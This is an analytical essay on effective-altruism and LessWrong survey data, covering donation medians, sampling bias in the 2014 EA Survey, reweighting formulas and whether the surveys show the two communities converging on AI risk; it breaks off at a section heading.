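The top 1%, about six people, each gave at least $108,000, and together they supplied almost half of the money. One of them gave $2 million. The report counts donors to each charity but not dollars, so it doesn't show which cause received the most, and a single gift of $2 million could have put almost any charity first.

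Effective altruists with incomes over $10,000 gave a median of 3.2% of their income and a mean of 11%. Of these 362 people, 84 gave 10% or more. The median donation was $200 among students and $940 among non-students.

*The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* covered donations made in 2014. The total rose to $6.77 million, but the median fell to $330. The same three poverty charities had the most donors, and 885 people gave to at least one organisation that was part of the movement or recommended by it. The survey did not ask how much they gave to each charity, so those amounts are unknown, as they are for the previous survey.

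The lower median may reflect an influx of new members rather than a decline in generosity. Dan Keys pointed out that many respondents had joined only in 2015. A member of the survey team then recalculated the median for the 467 people who had become involved by 2013 and got $1,500, but warned that this might be too high because less committed people from those years may have left the movement. Among 56 people who had reported donations in both surveys, the median change was an increase of $296.

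The low median still worried some members. *ea donations* (2016), a blog post on the 2015 results, looked at people "earning to give", who take well-paid jobs to donate. The survey had 316 of them, and they gave $2.72 million, or 40% of the total. But this group included people who only planned to earn to give later. The group's 236 non-students gave a median of $783. The median was $1,933 for the 112 non-students who thought it better to act now and $131 for the 59 who preferred to invest and act later.

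The post called the $1,933 figure "severely embarrassing", though less so than the overall median. It quoted Rohin Shah, who calculated that, assuming a $100,000 salary, this was about 2% of income, roughly what an average American household gives. The split between acting now and later explains much of the low median among people earning to give.

Donations remained skewed in later years. The *EA Survey 2017 Series* reports a median of $250 for 2015 and $655 for 2016, with means of $6,498 and $9,510.

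GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2015* records $17.4 million in donations to its recommended charities in 2013. Good Ventures, a foundation and the movement's biggest funder, gave $9.25 million of this, nearly twice what all respondents to the 2014 EA Survey together reported giving to all charities. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about the choices of individual members than about the movement's whole budget.

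### Did the median effective altruist give nothing?

The blogger su3su2u1 thought the donation figures showed that effective altruists did not practise what they preached. In *Portrait of EAs I know*, a Tumblr exchange, su3su2u1 described people who spent several hundred hours in 2013 arguing about the best way to donate and then gave $200. Asked about the sample, su3su2u1 admitted it was only a few people, but said the median effective altruist in the LessWrong survey had given nothing.

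Su3su2u1 also said, correctly, that $200 was enough to be in the top 60% of donors in the EA Survey. The threshold was $198.91.

A student who ran an effective altruism club replied angrily that many members were in debt and skipping meals. She thought that people with a stable income should give 10% and rich people more than half, but that people who could not afford to give were still useful and welcome. Alexander used himself as an example. He had discovered effective altruism around the time he was in medical school and had little to give. Once he had a paid hospital job, he began donating 10% of his salary, about $5,000 a year, and he hoped eventually to give $25,000 to $50,000. He said that five years earlier he would have written enthusiastically about the movement and reported giving $0 on the survey.

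Neither reply included a check of the claim about the median, but Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, checked it in *LWer Effective Altruism donations, 2013–2014*. Branwen combined the public survey data for both years and removed 2014 respondents who had taken an earlier survey, leaving 2,253 people. The median donation was $100 for effective altruists and $42.50 for others.

So su3su2u1 was wrong that the median effective altruist donated nothing. In the discussion under *LW survey*, the LessWrong post about this analysis, Branwen suggested that su3su2u1 might have counted blank answers as zeros. That doesn't explain the claim for 2013. Only 56 of the 468 effective altruists left their donations blank, so for the median to be zero, at least 178 of the other 412 (43%) would need to have given nothing. In the whole sample, 36% gave nothing, and a commenter's charts showed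 that effective altruists were less likely than others to give nothing in every age group. Su3su2u1 may instead have read the wrong line of the results, since the median gift to MIRI or CFAR was zero.

Still, $100 is not much for a movement that encourages people to give a tenth of their income. Branwen used a Wilcoxon test, which compares people's ranks instead of their dollar amounts, so one huge gift can't determine the result. If the two groups gave alike, a difference this strong would appear by chance about once in 20 million samples. But the estimated typical gap was only $20, with a 95% confidence interval from almost nothing to $50. In 2013, the gap between the means was $1,980.

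### Age, income and the label

Branwen then tested Alexander's explanation that many effective altruists were too young and poor to give much. The method was regression, which estimates how donations vary with one characteristic when the others stay the same. The simplest version was approximately

log(1 + donation) = −2.06 + 1.27 × EA + 0.04 × takes part + 0.094 × age + 0.32 × log(1 + income)

Here "EA" is 1 for people who accept the label and 0 for others, and "takes part" is 1 for people who participate in the community and 0 for others. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal steps, so the few huge donations do not dominate. The extra 1 is needed because zero has no logarithm.

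For a 25-year-old earning $30,000 who takes no part in the community, the formula predicts a donation of about $36 without the effective altruist label and $130 with it. For a 45-year-old with the same income, the predictions are about $240 and $860. This supports Alexander's point that older and richer people give more, and shows that effective altruists gave more than others of the same age and income.

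The exact size of the difference is much less certain. This version used only 347 people because the 2013 survey had no question about taking part, which excluded everyone from that year. A more complex model that kept all 2,253 people also found that effective altruists gave more.

Commenters also objected to adding $1, rather than a larger amount, to donations before taking logarithms. With $1, the step from giving nothing to giving $100 counts as 4.6 and the step from $100 to $5,000 as only 3.9, so the result depends largely on who gave anything at all. Adding $100 instead reduces the first step to 0.7 and the second to 3.2. Branwen doubted that the choice mattered, but one commenter reran the analysis and found that the effect of being an effective altruist fell from about 1.8 to 1.0 with $100 and to 0.5 with $1,000, though it remained statistically significant each time. The direction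 of the result therefore holds, but any claim that effective altruists gave "three times as much" depends on an arbitrary choice of how much to add.

Branwen was also cautious about future donations, because the data included hardly any older effective altruists. If a 20-year-old gives $60 instead of $20 but would have given $50,000 at age 50 anyway, the movement has added only $40. The surveys did not follow anyone through a career, so they can't show how much the movement changes lifetime giving.

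The donations were self-reported as well. Effective altruists seemed to report more exact figures, while others more often used round numbers. One commenter thought people who guessed would overstate their giving more than people who looked it up. If so, the real gap was larger than the survey showed. But effective altruists may have felt more pressure to look generous, which would make the real gap smaller.

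The two sides were partly arguing about different questions. Branwen said that total donations mattered most, since effective altruists want to do as much good as possible. A critic asked whether a hundred effective altruists would be less hypocritical if one gave $1 million and 99 gave nothing than if each gave $100. Branwen answered that raising $1 million instead of $10,000 would be a success. The larger sum would do more good, but hypocrisy is a charge against individuals, and one person's donation doesn't make the other 99 less hypocritical. The median donation, preferably adjusted for income, is the better measure for su3su2u1's accusation, and the total is better for judging what the movement achieved.

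A low donation doesn't prove hypocrisy either. In the forum thread *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists Results*, a commenter looked at the people who reported donating nothing and found that most were students, had low incomes, or had given or pledged money at other times. Few of the non-donors fell outside these groups.

### Comparing the surveys with MIRI's accounts

Readers can check the LessWrong totals against the contributions that MIRI declared in its tax filings, which are listed in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

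| Year | Contributions to MIRI | Gifts reported by LessWrong respondents | Reported gifts as a share of contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $366,000 to MIRI or CFAR | 28% |
| 2014 | $1,237,556 | $517,000 to MIRI or CFAR | 42% |
| 2015 | $1,584,114 | $142,000 to MIRI alone (2016 survey) | 9% |

The first two percentages are upper limits on the share of MIRI's income that these respondents supplied, because some of their money went to CFAR. The years match only roughly, since respondents reported on the past year and the 2016 survey was in spring. The reported totals are at least believable, because they do not exceed what MIRI received. LessWrong respondents could have been an important source of MIRI's income in 2013 and 2014, but they did not provide most of it.

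MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014) shows where much of the rest came from. Between March 2013 and February 2014, MIRI raised about $1.66 million, more than half of it from three donors. The entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave $525,000 in cryptocurrency, the investor Peter Thiel gave $250,000, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave $100,000. The total differs from the tax figure partly because MIRI counted from March to keep its winter fundraiser in one year. It switched to calendar years in its *2014 review* (2015), after changing its accounting method.

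The largest gift in the 2013 LessWrong survey was at most about $145,000, so the survey can't have included McCaleb's or Thiel's. Other individuals gave MIRI $690,000, including employer matching. If all of the $366,000 that LessWrong respondents reported had gone to MIRI, it would have made up about half of the $690,000.

The survey totals probably understate LessWrong's influence on MIRI's funding. MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across it. Of about 35 who replied, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias or LessWrong, and four named his Harry Potter fan fiction. Some of these donors may never have taken a LessWrong survey.

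MIRI also reported that it was very hard to win donors who had not already spent time with ideas about effective altruism, rationality or AI risk. It planned to keep looking for donors in those circles and to direct new contacts there before asking them for money.

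## Who answered, who did not, and how much it matters

The overlap figures, cause rankings and donation totals all come from people who saw a questionnaire and chose to fill it in. How badly this distorts the results became a public dispute in 2015, when Gregory Lewis, who had read drafts of the report on the 2014 EA Survey, criticized the published version. The survey team had already compared its data with several other sources, and those comparisons suggest that uneven publicity moved some results by a few percentage points and others by ten or more. They provide much less evidence about people who saw the survey but did not fill it in.

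### Gregory Lewis's case against the 2014 EA Survey

Lewis began his reply to Hurford and colleagues with an analogy. Someone surveying the Christians of Oxford asks the local clergy to spread the word. The Catholic priest promises to announce the survey at the end of his sermon. The Anglican vicar is unavailable, but a secretary offers to mention it in the next newsletter, and the evangelical pastor declines. The respondents are overwhelmingly Catholic, mostly White and Hispanic, and strongly opposed to abortion and many forms of contraception. They don't represent Oxford's Christians, because the survey mostly reached the congregation that heard the announcement.

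Lewis argued that effective altruism has distinct subgroups, and that people who spend time on LessWrong tend to differ from people around Giving What We Can. LessWrong readers were probably over-represented in the survey. LessWrong put it on its main page, which Lewis guessed reached an unusually large share of the site's readers, while Giving What We Can did not email it to its members.

Oversampling LessWrong readers would distort the results because they were more likely than other effective altruists to have discovered effective altruism through LessWrong, to live in the San Francisco Bay Area and to care about AI, and the survey asked about all of these. By contrast, a survey that reached too many people born in March would still give a fair picture of which causes effective altruists support. Lewis thought the bias affected almost exactly the questions people most wanted answered.

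Nobody could simply subtract the bias, because nobody knew how large it was. Lewis said he would not be surprised if the survey had over-sampled LessWrong readers by 5–10%, or by a factor of three. Suppose he believes that half of effective altruists are men and expects the survey to overstate that share by 15 percentage points. The survey then reports 90%. He would mostly conclude that the survey was more biased than he had thought, and might raise his own estimate only to 52%. (He put the overstatement at 28 points in that case, but 90 minus 52 is 38.)

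A bigger sample would not have helped, because it would have been skewed in the same way. As Lewis understood it, the organisers had hoped to avoid the problem by reaching nearly everyone. He called this highly over-confident and asked when a voluntary survey had ever captured 90% of its target population.

He concluded that the data were extremely unreliable and possibly worse than nothing. He also doubted that they justified the team's work and the couple of hundred hours he estimated respondents had spent on the questionnaire.

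The argument is strong except for its last step, that the survey is worse than nothing. In the example about gender, a careful reader moves from 50% to 52%, so he learns very little but isn't misled. The last step requires readers to forget to discount the survey, and Gaensbauer's use of the cause counts suggests that some probably did.

### What the survey team replied

David Moss answered that the team would have used a list of effective altruists, or a group it could trust to represent them, but knew of neither. Hurford and colleagues also argue in their report that researchers who study runners or environmental organisations publish results from convenience samples too, and that a survey of 813 people is probably more representative than one member's impression of the movement.

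The comparison with other researchers is weak, since a common method can still give wrong answers. The comparison with personal impressions is better. A member in Oxford who mostly knows people from Giving What We Can also has a convenience sample, but it is much smaller, and he has no record of how he met the people in it. However, he probably knows his experience is partial, whereas a table with percentages to one decimal place can look more exact than it is. Hurford and colleagues tried to guard against this by writing about "EAs in our sample" instead of effective altruists in general.

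The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. When someone asked which analyses would still be useful, Lewis recommended comparing groups within the sample. Too many LessWrong readers and too few animal advocates would distort the overall average, but one could still compare the two groups, and the team had the data to do so. Someone with relevant expertise had raised the sampling problem within hours of the launch, and Lewis credited the organisers with responding by tracking which link each person used.

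### Did it matter which link people used?

Having too many respondents from one link would matter little if people gave similar answers however they reached the survey. To check this, Hurford and colleagues compared the three largest groups they could identify: 288 people who used the LessWrong link, 165 who used the EA Facebook link and 121 whom the organisers had contacted personally.

| 2014 EA Survey | LessWrong link | EA Facebook link | Personal contact |
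|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 84.5% | 76.7% | 70.1% |
| Vegetarian or vegan | 21.2% | 35.2% | 28.9% |
| Students | 33.0% | 53.4% | 45.2% |
| Support work on poverty | 65.6% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| Support work on existential risk | 45.5% | 40.0% | 33.9% |
| Median income, non-students | $50,000 | $29,400 | $19,091 |
| Median donation, non-students | $1,000 | $905 | $324 |

The groups clearly differed in gender, diet, income and the proportion of students. Hurford and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in donations or choice of cause, and took this as a sign that over-sampling was less of a problem than they had feared.

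That conclusion is too reassuring. As with the 2015 results, a non-significant difference does not show that the groups agreed. Support for poverty work was ten points lower among LessWrong arrivals than among Facebook arrivals, and support for existential-risk work was nearly 12 points higher among LessWrong arrivals than among personal contacts. Lewis pointed out that many of the differences between the groups were 10–20 points, large enough to matter in practice.

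### Two contradictory statements about existential risk

The report is inconsistent about whether people from LessWrong were more likely to support existential-risk work, the difference that matters most for AI. In the main text, Hurford and colleagues write that people from LessWrong were more likely to, adding "no surprise there". In the appendix, they call it surprising that LessWrong arrivals were *not* significantly more likely to, but in that appendix's table the difference is significant at the 0.1% level.

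The published percentages are enough to repeat the test. They correspond to 131 supporters among the 288 LessWrong arrivals, 66 among the 165 from Facebook and 41 among the 121 personal contacts, or 238 of 574 people (41.5%) altogether. If all three groups held the same view, one would expect about 119, 68 and 50 supporters. The chi-square test adds up the gaps between the actual and expected numbers, for supporters and non-supporters alike:

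χ² = sum of (actual − expected)² ÷ expected ≈ 4.9

With three groups, chance alone would produce a value this high about one time in twelve (p ≈ 0.085). The result is not significant at the usual 5% level, let alone the 0.1% level, so the statement in the appendix is right for these three groups.

Lewis had suggested that comparing LessWrong arrivals with everyone else might reveal differences that a three-way test missed. Combining the Facebook and personal-contact groups gives 37.4% support, against 45.5% for LessWrong, with a p-value of almost exactly 0.05. Whether the difference is statistically significant therefore depends on how one groups the respondents. A more useful summary is that LessWrong arrivals were about eight points more supportive, plus or minus about eight points.

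A footnote probably explains the three asterisks in the table. Hurford and colleagues ran their tests on all the referral categories, including about 240 people they could not track or who came through minor links. The table leaves out these people's answers, but subtraction gives some of them. In the whole survey, 301 people ticked "Existential risk (other)", the option for risks besides AI. If the existential-risk row counts that option, only 63 of the remaining 239 people (26%) ticked it. Adding them as a fourth group raises the chi-square value to about 22, which is significant at the 0.1% level.

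About 75% of these people supported work on poverty, a higher share than among the people the team could track, so they had not simply skipped the question about causes. Some may have come from Animal Charity Evaluators, because the code notes for .impact's project say that the group ran its own version of the questionnaire and that the analysts added the answers to the main data. The largest difference over existential risk seems to have been between the people in the published comparison and the people missing from it.

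### Links and memories

The team also asked respondents where they had found the survey, and their answers often did not match the link they had used. Only 45% of the people who came through the LessWrong link said they had found the survey on LessWrong. For the EA Facebook link, the figure was 22%.

Many of the others did not name a competing source. Hurford and colleagues list 282 people under "Other, unspecified", so part of the disagreement may come from vague answers. But vague answers don't explain the Facebook figures as well. Of the 160 people who named the Facebook group, only about 36 had used the Facebook link. The other 124 or so remembered finding the survey in the group but arrived by some other route.

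Hurford and colleagues suggested that many people followed both sites, saw the survey twice and clicked the second time. If so, the groups were less separate than the links imply, and "LessWrong arrivals" included people who could equally have come from Facebook. This makes differences between the groups harder to interpret. Two communities can look alike because their members hold similar views or because many people belong to both.

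Later surveys had the same problem. In their account of the 2017 EA Survey's methods, McGeoch and Hurford found that 73% of those who used the link in the EA Newsletter said they had heard of the survey there. They considered the links more reliable than people's memories. A link accurately records the last click, but it doesn't show which community the person felt part of.

### LessWrong's effective altruists in two surveys

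The 2013 LessWrong survey and the 2014 EA Survey both reached effective altruists who used LessWrong. If both samples had been representative, these respondents should have looked much the same in each survey. Hurford and colleagues compared them and acknowledged that they matched poorly.

The people in the EA Survey were older and less often students, and they also reported giving far more money. Among non-students, their median donation was $1,000, compared with $50 for the effective altruists in the LessWrong survey. Income and timing can't account for a gap this large, because their median income was only a quarter higher ($50,000 against $40,000) and both surveys asked about giving in roughly the same year.

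The $50 median for non-student effective altruists looks too low, and the analysts may have used the wrong group. It equals the median for all respondents to the 2013 LessWrong survey, including students and people who rejected the effective altruist label. Gwern Branwen's median for effective altruists was $100 even with students included. Even a corrected figure of two or three hundred dollars would leave a large gap.

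Self-selection is the most likely reason for the rest. A LessWrong reader who had donated $1,000 to charity had more reason to open a survey of effective altruists than one who liked the idea but had given nothing. The LessWrong survey asked about dozens of other subjects and probably attracted both. McGeoch and Hurford found a milder version of the same pattern in 2017, when they compared EA Survey respondents from Slate Star Codex with the effective altruists in a survey of about 5,500 of that blog's readers. The two groups matched on many characteristics, but the EA Survey group gave slightly more and earned slightly less.

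Some of the other comparisons between the 2013 and 2014 surveys are unreliable. Hurford and colleagues mark the difference between 76.1% and 78.7% in the share of consequentialists (people who judge actions by their results) as significant at the 1% level. But with groups of 277 and 432 people, chance would produce a gap that large about four times in ten. Either the percentages or the significance marks must be wrong.

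The donation questions may have led a second group of people to drop out. Bernadette Young, who had given feedback on the report, noticed that 30 to 50 people had skipped each of the earlier questions, but 150 to 220 had skipped each one from the income and donation questions onwards. She suggested that some people had stopped to look up their finances and never come back. Tom Ash confirmed that the questions about gender, age and student status came at the end, so those results mostly describe people who continued past the questions about money.

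### A random draw from the Facebook group

The team tried random sampling once. About two months after the launch, it drew 200 names from the EA Facebook group's membership list, sent each person a message explaining why a random sample was valuable, and offered a chance to win $250. Twenty-eight people (14%) took the survey.

| EA Facebook group | Came through the link (165) | Random draw (28) |
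|---|---|---|
| Support work on poverty | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Support work on existential risk | 40.0% | 39.3% |
| Support environmentalism | 43.6% | 53.6% |
| Male | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Students | 53.4% | 34.6% |
| Consequentialist | 77.2% | 92.6% |
| Median donation, non-students | $905 | $700 |

The figures for poverty and existential risk are very close, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the 39.3% represents only 11 of 28 people. Even if those 28 had been a perfect random sample, the true figure for the group could plausibly have been anywhere from 24% to 58%. The proportion of students differed by nearly 19 points, and even that difference was not statistically significant. Hurford and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was too small for most statistical tests to be useful.

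The low response rate also undid much of the benefit of choosing names at random. The 28 people who replied may have been more interested in effective altruism than those who did not, and some of the 172 names that gave no reply may have been spam accounts. The group had 4,247 members in November 2014, but its administrators believed that many were spam.

One commenter thought the Facebook group might be close to representative of the whole movement and proposed comparing the random draw with all the survey's respondents. Moss disagreed, because he had expected the group to be unrepresentative from the start. Lewis thought the group probably had too many young, computer-literate people, but he saw no strong reason why it should favour animals over poverty, for example. He would have trusted the percentages more if the team had surveyed only that group.

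He warned, however, against trying to recreate such a survey by keeping only the people who used the Facebook link. Many people belonged to both communities and had happened to click the LessWrong link, so removing them would underrepresent LessWrong readers in the Facebook group instead of overrepresenting them. The 2015 team avoided this problem by releasing the survey to the Facebook group first, though members still chose whether to answer.

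### How many Giving What We Can members answered?

Lewis's complaint about Giving What We Can is hard to test because the survey has no count of the organisation's members. As a substitute, Hurford and colleagues counted people who gave at least 10% of their income. They found 72, while the organisation had 644 members, and conceded that they might have missed a large part of its membership. Elsewhere they count 84 such donors without explaining the difference.

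Either number equals only 11–13% of the membership, but that is not a response rate. Students with the smaller pledge, people who had joined after 2013 and members who had broken their pledge could all have answered the survey without appearing among the 72. But some people who gave 10% had never joined Giving What We Can.

Better figures exist for later years. *Methodology*, by Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that took over the EA Survey, reports that 19% of Giving What We Can members took part in 2018. Informal polls suggested response rates of about 40% among users of the effective altruism forum, 43% among members of local groups and 39% in an Oxford office shared by several effective altruist organisations. Even with better publicity, people in these more active parts of the movement seem to have been about twice as likely to answer as Giving What We Can members. This makes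 Lewis's worry about 2014 quite plausible, though his threefold figure remains a guess.

The team's remaining comparisons show how much a result can depend on who runs the survey. In 2013, Charity Science had interviewed 42 effective altruists, mostly found through its founders' contacts. Three-quarters were men, as in the EA Survey, but their median donation was 10% of income, compared with 3.3% in the EA Survey. Hurford and colleagues reasonably suspected that the founders knew unusually generous people. Among donors who gave at least $2,000, two-thirds in the EA Survey were in their twenties, compared with 35% in GiveWell's survey of its own donors. GiveWell also attracts donors who have never considered themselves effective altruists, so this difference does not prove that either survey was wrong.

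### How far over-representation moves a percentage

McGeoch and Hurford use an invented example to show how uneven response rates can distort a result. In it, Slate Star Codex has 500 effective altruist readers, all men, and 400 of them take a survey. The EA Facebook group has 1,000 members, all women, and 100 of them take it. Men make up 33% of the two groups together but 80% of the respondents.

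A short formula gives the size of the error. Let *s* be a group's share of the sample and *t* its true share of the population. Let *g* be the percentage of that group who give a certain answer, and *r* the percentage among everyone else. The survey reports *sg* + (1 − *s*)*r*, while the true figure is *tg* + (1 − *t*)*r*. Subtracting one from the other leaves

bias = (*s* − *t*) × (*g* − *r*)

The bias is the group's excess share of the sample multiplied by how much the group differs from the rest. In the invented example, Slate Star Codex readers are 80% of the sample but 33% of the population, an excess of 47 points. They differ completely from the others in gender, so the bias is 47 × 100%, or 47 points. Even a large excess causes little bias on a question that the groups answer similarly.

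In the 2014 EA Survey, the 288 LessWrong arrivals made up 35.4% of the 813 effective altruists. Suppose this was three times their true share, as Lewis thought possible. Their true share would be 11.8%, and the excess 23.6 points. Using the count of 301 supporters, 45.5% of LessWrong arrivals supported work on existential risk, compared with 32.4% of everyone else. The bias is therefore

23.6% × (45.5 − 32.4) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

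The true figure would be 33.9% instead of 37.0%, a difference of 3.1 points. The difference is similar (2.7 points) with only the three groups the team could track, so it does not depend heavily on the people whose answers had to be worked out by subtraction.

The effect on how people first heard of effective altruism is probably much larger. The report does not break down this question by link, but Lewis expected it to show a bigger difference than the others. Suppose 60% of the respondents who arrived through LessWrong's link, or 173 people, had first heard of the movement there. Then only 82 of the other 525 respondents (16%) would have given that answer. The table applies different levels of over-representation to both questions.

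| LessWrong arrivals' share of the sample, relative to their true share | True share | Support for existential-risk work | First heard through LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35.4% | 37.0% | 31.4% |
| 1.1 times | 32.2% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| 2 times | 17.7% | 34.7% | 23.5% |
| 3 times | 11.8% | 33.9% | 20.9% |

Correcting for threefold over-representation would lower the existential-risk figure by about a twelfth and the first-heard figure by a third. The 60% is an assumption, but even at the extreme, if everyone who first heard through LessWrong had used the LessWrong link, the corrected figure in the bottom row would be 10.5%. Anyone could use the public data to replace the assumption with the real number.

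Poverty clearly remains the leading cause under this test. LessWrong arrivals were less likely than others to support it, so correcting for them would raise its support by about two points. The order in the middle of the list is much less certain. Only ten supporters separated other existential risks, animals and politics, so a shift of three points, or about 24 people, could change their order.

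Support for work on AI risk may have been more sensitive to over-representation of respondents who came from LessWrong. The report does not break this support down by the link people followed to the survey, and those who came from LessWrong may have differed more from others over AI than over existential risks in general. If they were 20 percentage points more likely to support AI work, threefold over-representation would have inflated the published 41% by nearly five points, and the corrected figure would still be more than a third.

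An error of this size in the LessWrong share is plausible, because the share evidently depended heavily on how prominently each site advertised the survey. In 2017, only 19 of 856 respondents (2.2%) came through the LessWrong link, according to McGeoch and Hurford. The movement had grown in the meantime, and many rationalists may have used the Slate Star Codex link, but a fall from 35% to 2% is too large to reflect a change in who effective altruists were.

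### What the formula cannot correct

Rethink Priorities explains that reweighting a group is certain to remove the bias only when the people who did not respond would have given the same mix of answers as the group as a whole. Giving each LessWrong arrival a third of the weight would correct for having too many of them, but it would not correct the bias if only the most enthusiastic of them answered.

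If a proportion *p* of a group responds, nonresponse causes an error of (1 − *p*) times the difference between those who respond and those who don't. Suppose that 40% of LessWrong's effective altruists took the survey, and 45% of those respondents supported work on existential risk. If only 35% of the others did, the true figure for the group is 39%, so the survey is six points too high, and changing the group's weight would not reveal the error.

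Nonresponse could distort the results more in the random draw from Facebook, where the response rate was 14%. If 39% of the people who replied supported existential-risk work but only 20% of those who ignored the message did, the true figure would be about 23%. There is no evidence that the difference was this large, and the data are equally compatible with no difference.

A group that the survey missed completely creates a similar problem. Suppose that 30% of effective altruists belonged to student societies where nobody heard about the survey, and that 15% of these members supported existential-risk work, compared with 37% of the people the survey reached. The true figure would be 30%, seven points below the published one. Hurford and colleagues recognised this danger, giving less engaged members of student groups as an example.

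Some questions are especially prone to this kind of bias. In *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, 64% of those who answered said the movement was welcoming and 9% said it was unwelcoming. A commenter pointed out that people who felt unwelcome were less likely to take the survey. Someone who left after an unpleasant first meeting would probably not have seen it.

Rethink Priorities looks for signs of this bias by comparing people who answer quickly with those who answer late, on the assumption that people who need several reminders resemble those who never respond. It also checks how much results vary between the links people used to reach the survey. In 2020, the proportion of men ranged from 59% among people who used a link shared by a friend or another respondent to 83% among those who had agreed in an earlier survey to receive an email. Such checks can show that a result is fragile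 but can't prove that it is right, because they only include people who eventually responded.

### Lurkers and people the LessWrong surveys never reached

Most respondents to the LessWrong surveys came from a single website, so these surveys were less likely to mix several communities in the wrong proportions. But nobody knew what share of the site's readers were lurkers.

About a third of 2014 respondents called themselves lurkers, but lurkers probably made up a much larger share of readers, since an occasional reader could miss a survey that stayed open for 27 days far more easily than a frequent poster could. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that people who took part on the site were 65% of respondents but only 20% of readers, and that they were five points more likely than lurkers to name unfriendly AI as the likeliest catastrophe. The survey would then overstate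 the AI figure for all readers by 45% × 5, or about two points. The direction of this assumed difference fits the 2011 finding that committed members chose AI more often.

A reader who checked one of the public survey files found that the average reported IQ was about 138 for both active users (people with karma) and lurkers (people without it). But only about a third of each group had given a score, and fewer than one person in a hundred in the general population scores that high. People with high scores were presumably more willing to report them, and this self-selection in both groups could explain why their averages were so close.

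The surveys before 2016 also missed people who had left LessWrong for other sites. The organiser of a later survey tested how much it matters where a survey is advertised, by arranging advertisements in one place at a time and counting new responses over the next day or two (*2023 survey results*, 2024). Responses rose and fell with the advertising. The same post gives a turnout of about 300 for 2017, a tenth of the 2016 figure. A community does not lose nine-tenths of its members in a year, so turnout is a poor measure of its size.

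### Joke answers, damaged rows and private records

Volunteers also had to deal with unserious answers. In the 2014 EA Survey, one person gave their age as seven and another entered "John". A commenter claimed that on many surveys more than 10% of people get a question wrong even when it tells them which answer to choose. Ash suggested adding such a question to the next EA Survey.

Random answers have little effect on a popular option's share. If 5% of the people who answered the LessWrong catastrophe question in 2014 had picked one of the eight disasters at random, unfriendly AI's share among the others would have been 17.9% instead of 17.6%. The effect is larger for rare options. In 2016, only 18 people chose nanotechnology, and random answers at the same rate would have accounted for about ten of them. Joke answers can distort averages most of all, since one false donation of $1 million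 among 1,000 answers would raise the mean by about $1,000.

The raw EA data also contained accidental errors. *Effective altruism survey results*, a web page published within days of the 2014 report, lets readers draw charts from the public file. It includes a warning that the sample may be unrepresentative and some subgroups tiny. The reader who built the page found that the first 17 rows had answers in the wrong columns, and Hurford confirmed that they were corrupted. Errors in 17 rows could alter a result that depends on a handful of people, but not a major finding.

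Private records affect people who reanalyse the LessWrong data more than they affect the published totals, because the public file omits them. Leaving them out made no difference to the share of effective altruists in 2013, but it could lower the donation totals. Wealthy donors have more reason than most to keep their answers private, and the largest single gift to MIRI or CFAR in the 2013 survey made up at least 15% of the money that respondents reported giving to the two charities. If that donor chose privacy, a total correctly recalculated from the public file would be lower than the published one by at least that much.

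## Whether the surveys can show convergence around AI risk

According to one account, the LessWrong and effective altruism communities came to share members between 2009 and 2016, and both came to worry about AI. In a stronger version, the worry spread from LessWrong to effective altruism. The surveys confirm that the communities shared hundreds of members by 2013, but they don't show the shared group growing as a proportion of either community. AI's rise among effective altruists' priorities appears only in comparisons that end in 2017 or later.

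### What convergence would look like

The account combines four claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the surveys offer |
|---|---|---|
| The communities shared members | A count of people in both at one time | Counts from 2013 onwards |
| The overlap grew | The same question put to similar samples in several years | LessWrong answers from 2013, 2014 and 2016, the last from a wider audience |
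| AI became a higher priority | The same question about priorities, repeated in each community | LessWrong answers about the likeliest disaster from 2011; comparable EA ratings only from 2015 |
| LessWrong influenced effective altruists | Records of what people believed before and after they met LessWrong's ideas | People's memories of how they found the movement |

Convergence also requires the gap between the two groups to shrink, which may not happen even if concern about AI rises in both. Suppose that 40% of LessWrong readers and 10% of effective altruists considered AI the most important cause in 2009, and that the figures in 2016 were 60% and 30%. Both shares would have risen, but they would still be 30 points apart. If the LessWrong figure had stayed at 40%, the gap would have shrunk to 10 points.

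Telling these cases apart would require asking both communities the same question at least twice, which nobody did. LessWrong respondents chose the disaster they thought most likely, while effective altruists ticked or rated causes. The size of the gap is therefore unknown even for 2014, the only year of the period in which both communities held a survey.

### Did the overlap grow?

The surveys support the claim that the two communities shared members. In 2013, 468 respondents to the LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists, and 255 respondents to the 2014 EA Survey had discovered the movement through LessWrong.

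Growth in the overlap is harder to establish because no survey asked about effective altruism before 2013. The overlap must have started near zero, since the name "effective altruism" did not exist when LessWrong opened, but this is true of any new movement's overlap with an older group. The surveys can't show whether LessWrong readers joined effective altruism steadily from 2009 or mostly in the year or two before the question appeared.

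After that, the share of LessWrong respondents who identified as effective altruists changed little. Among those who answered, it was 35% in 2013, 36% in 2014 and 39% in 2016, when ingres deliberately invited readers of other sites. Counting only the 354 people in 2016 who were active on LessWrong itself reduces the effect of that wider invitation. Of these, 38.4% identified as effective altruists, compared with 35.8% of those who answered in 2014. If these were random samples, the 2.7-point difference would have a standard error of about 2.9 points, so it could easily be chance. The comparison is still imperfect, because about a third of the 2014 respondents were lurkers. A 2015 survey of the site's usual audience would have helped, but nobody ran one.

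The share of effective altruists who first heard of the movement through LessWrong was falling by the end of the period. *EA Survey 2017 Series* ranks LessWrong second overall among the ways respondents first heard of the movement, but reports that it had dropped out of the top five as of 2016.

Other early sources also came to account for a smaller share of newcomers, so this need not mean that the communities were drifting apart. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2018 How Do People Get Involved in EA* reports that after 2012 Giving What We Can never introduced more than 5% of a year's newcomers. 80,000 Hours supplied 25% by 2018. A little over 200 respondents dated their first contact with the movement to 2009–2012, compared with 700 for 2017 alone. A source that sent the same number of people every year would therefore have lost most of its share.

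All these dates depend on respondents' memories. In one later EA Survey, six people said they had heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours in 2009 or 2010, before the organisation existed. Early recruits who later left are also missing from the surveys. If people who came through LessWrong were more likely to stay than people who came through Giving What We Can, LessWrong will look more important in the early years than it was.

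### Did AI become a higher priority?

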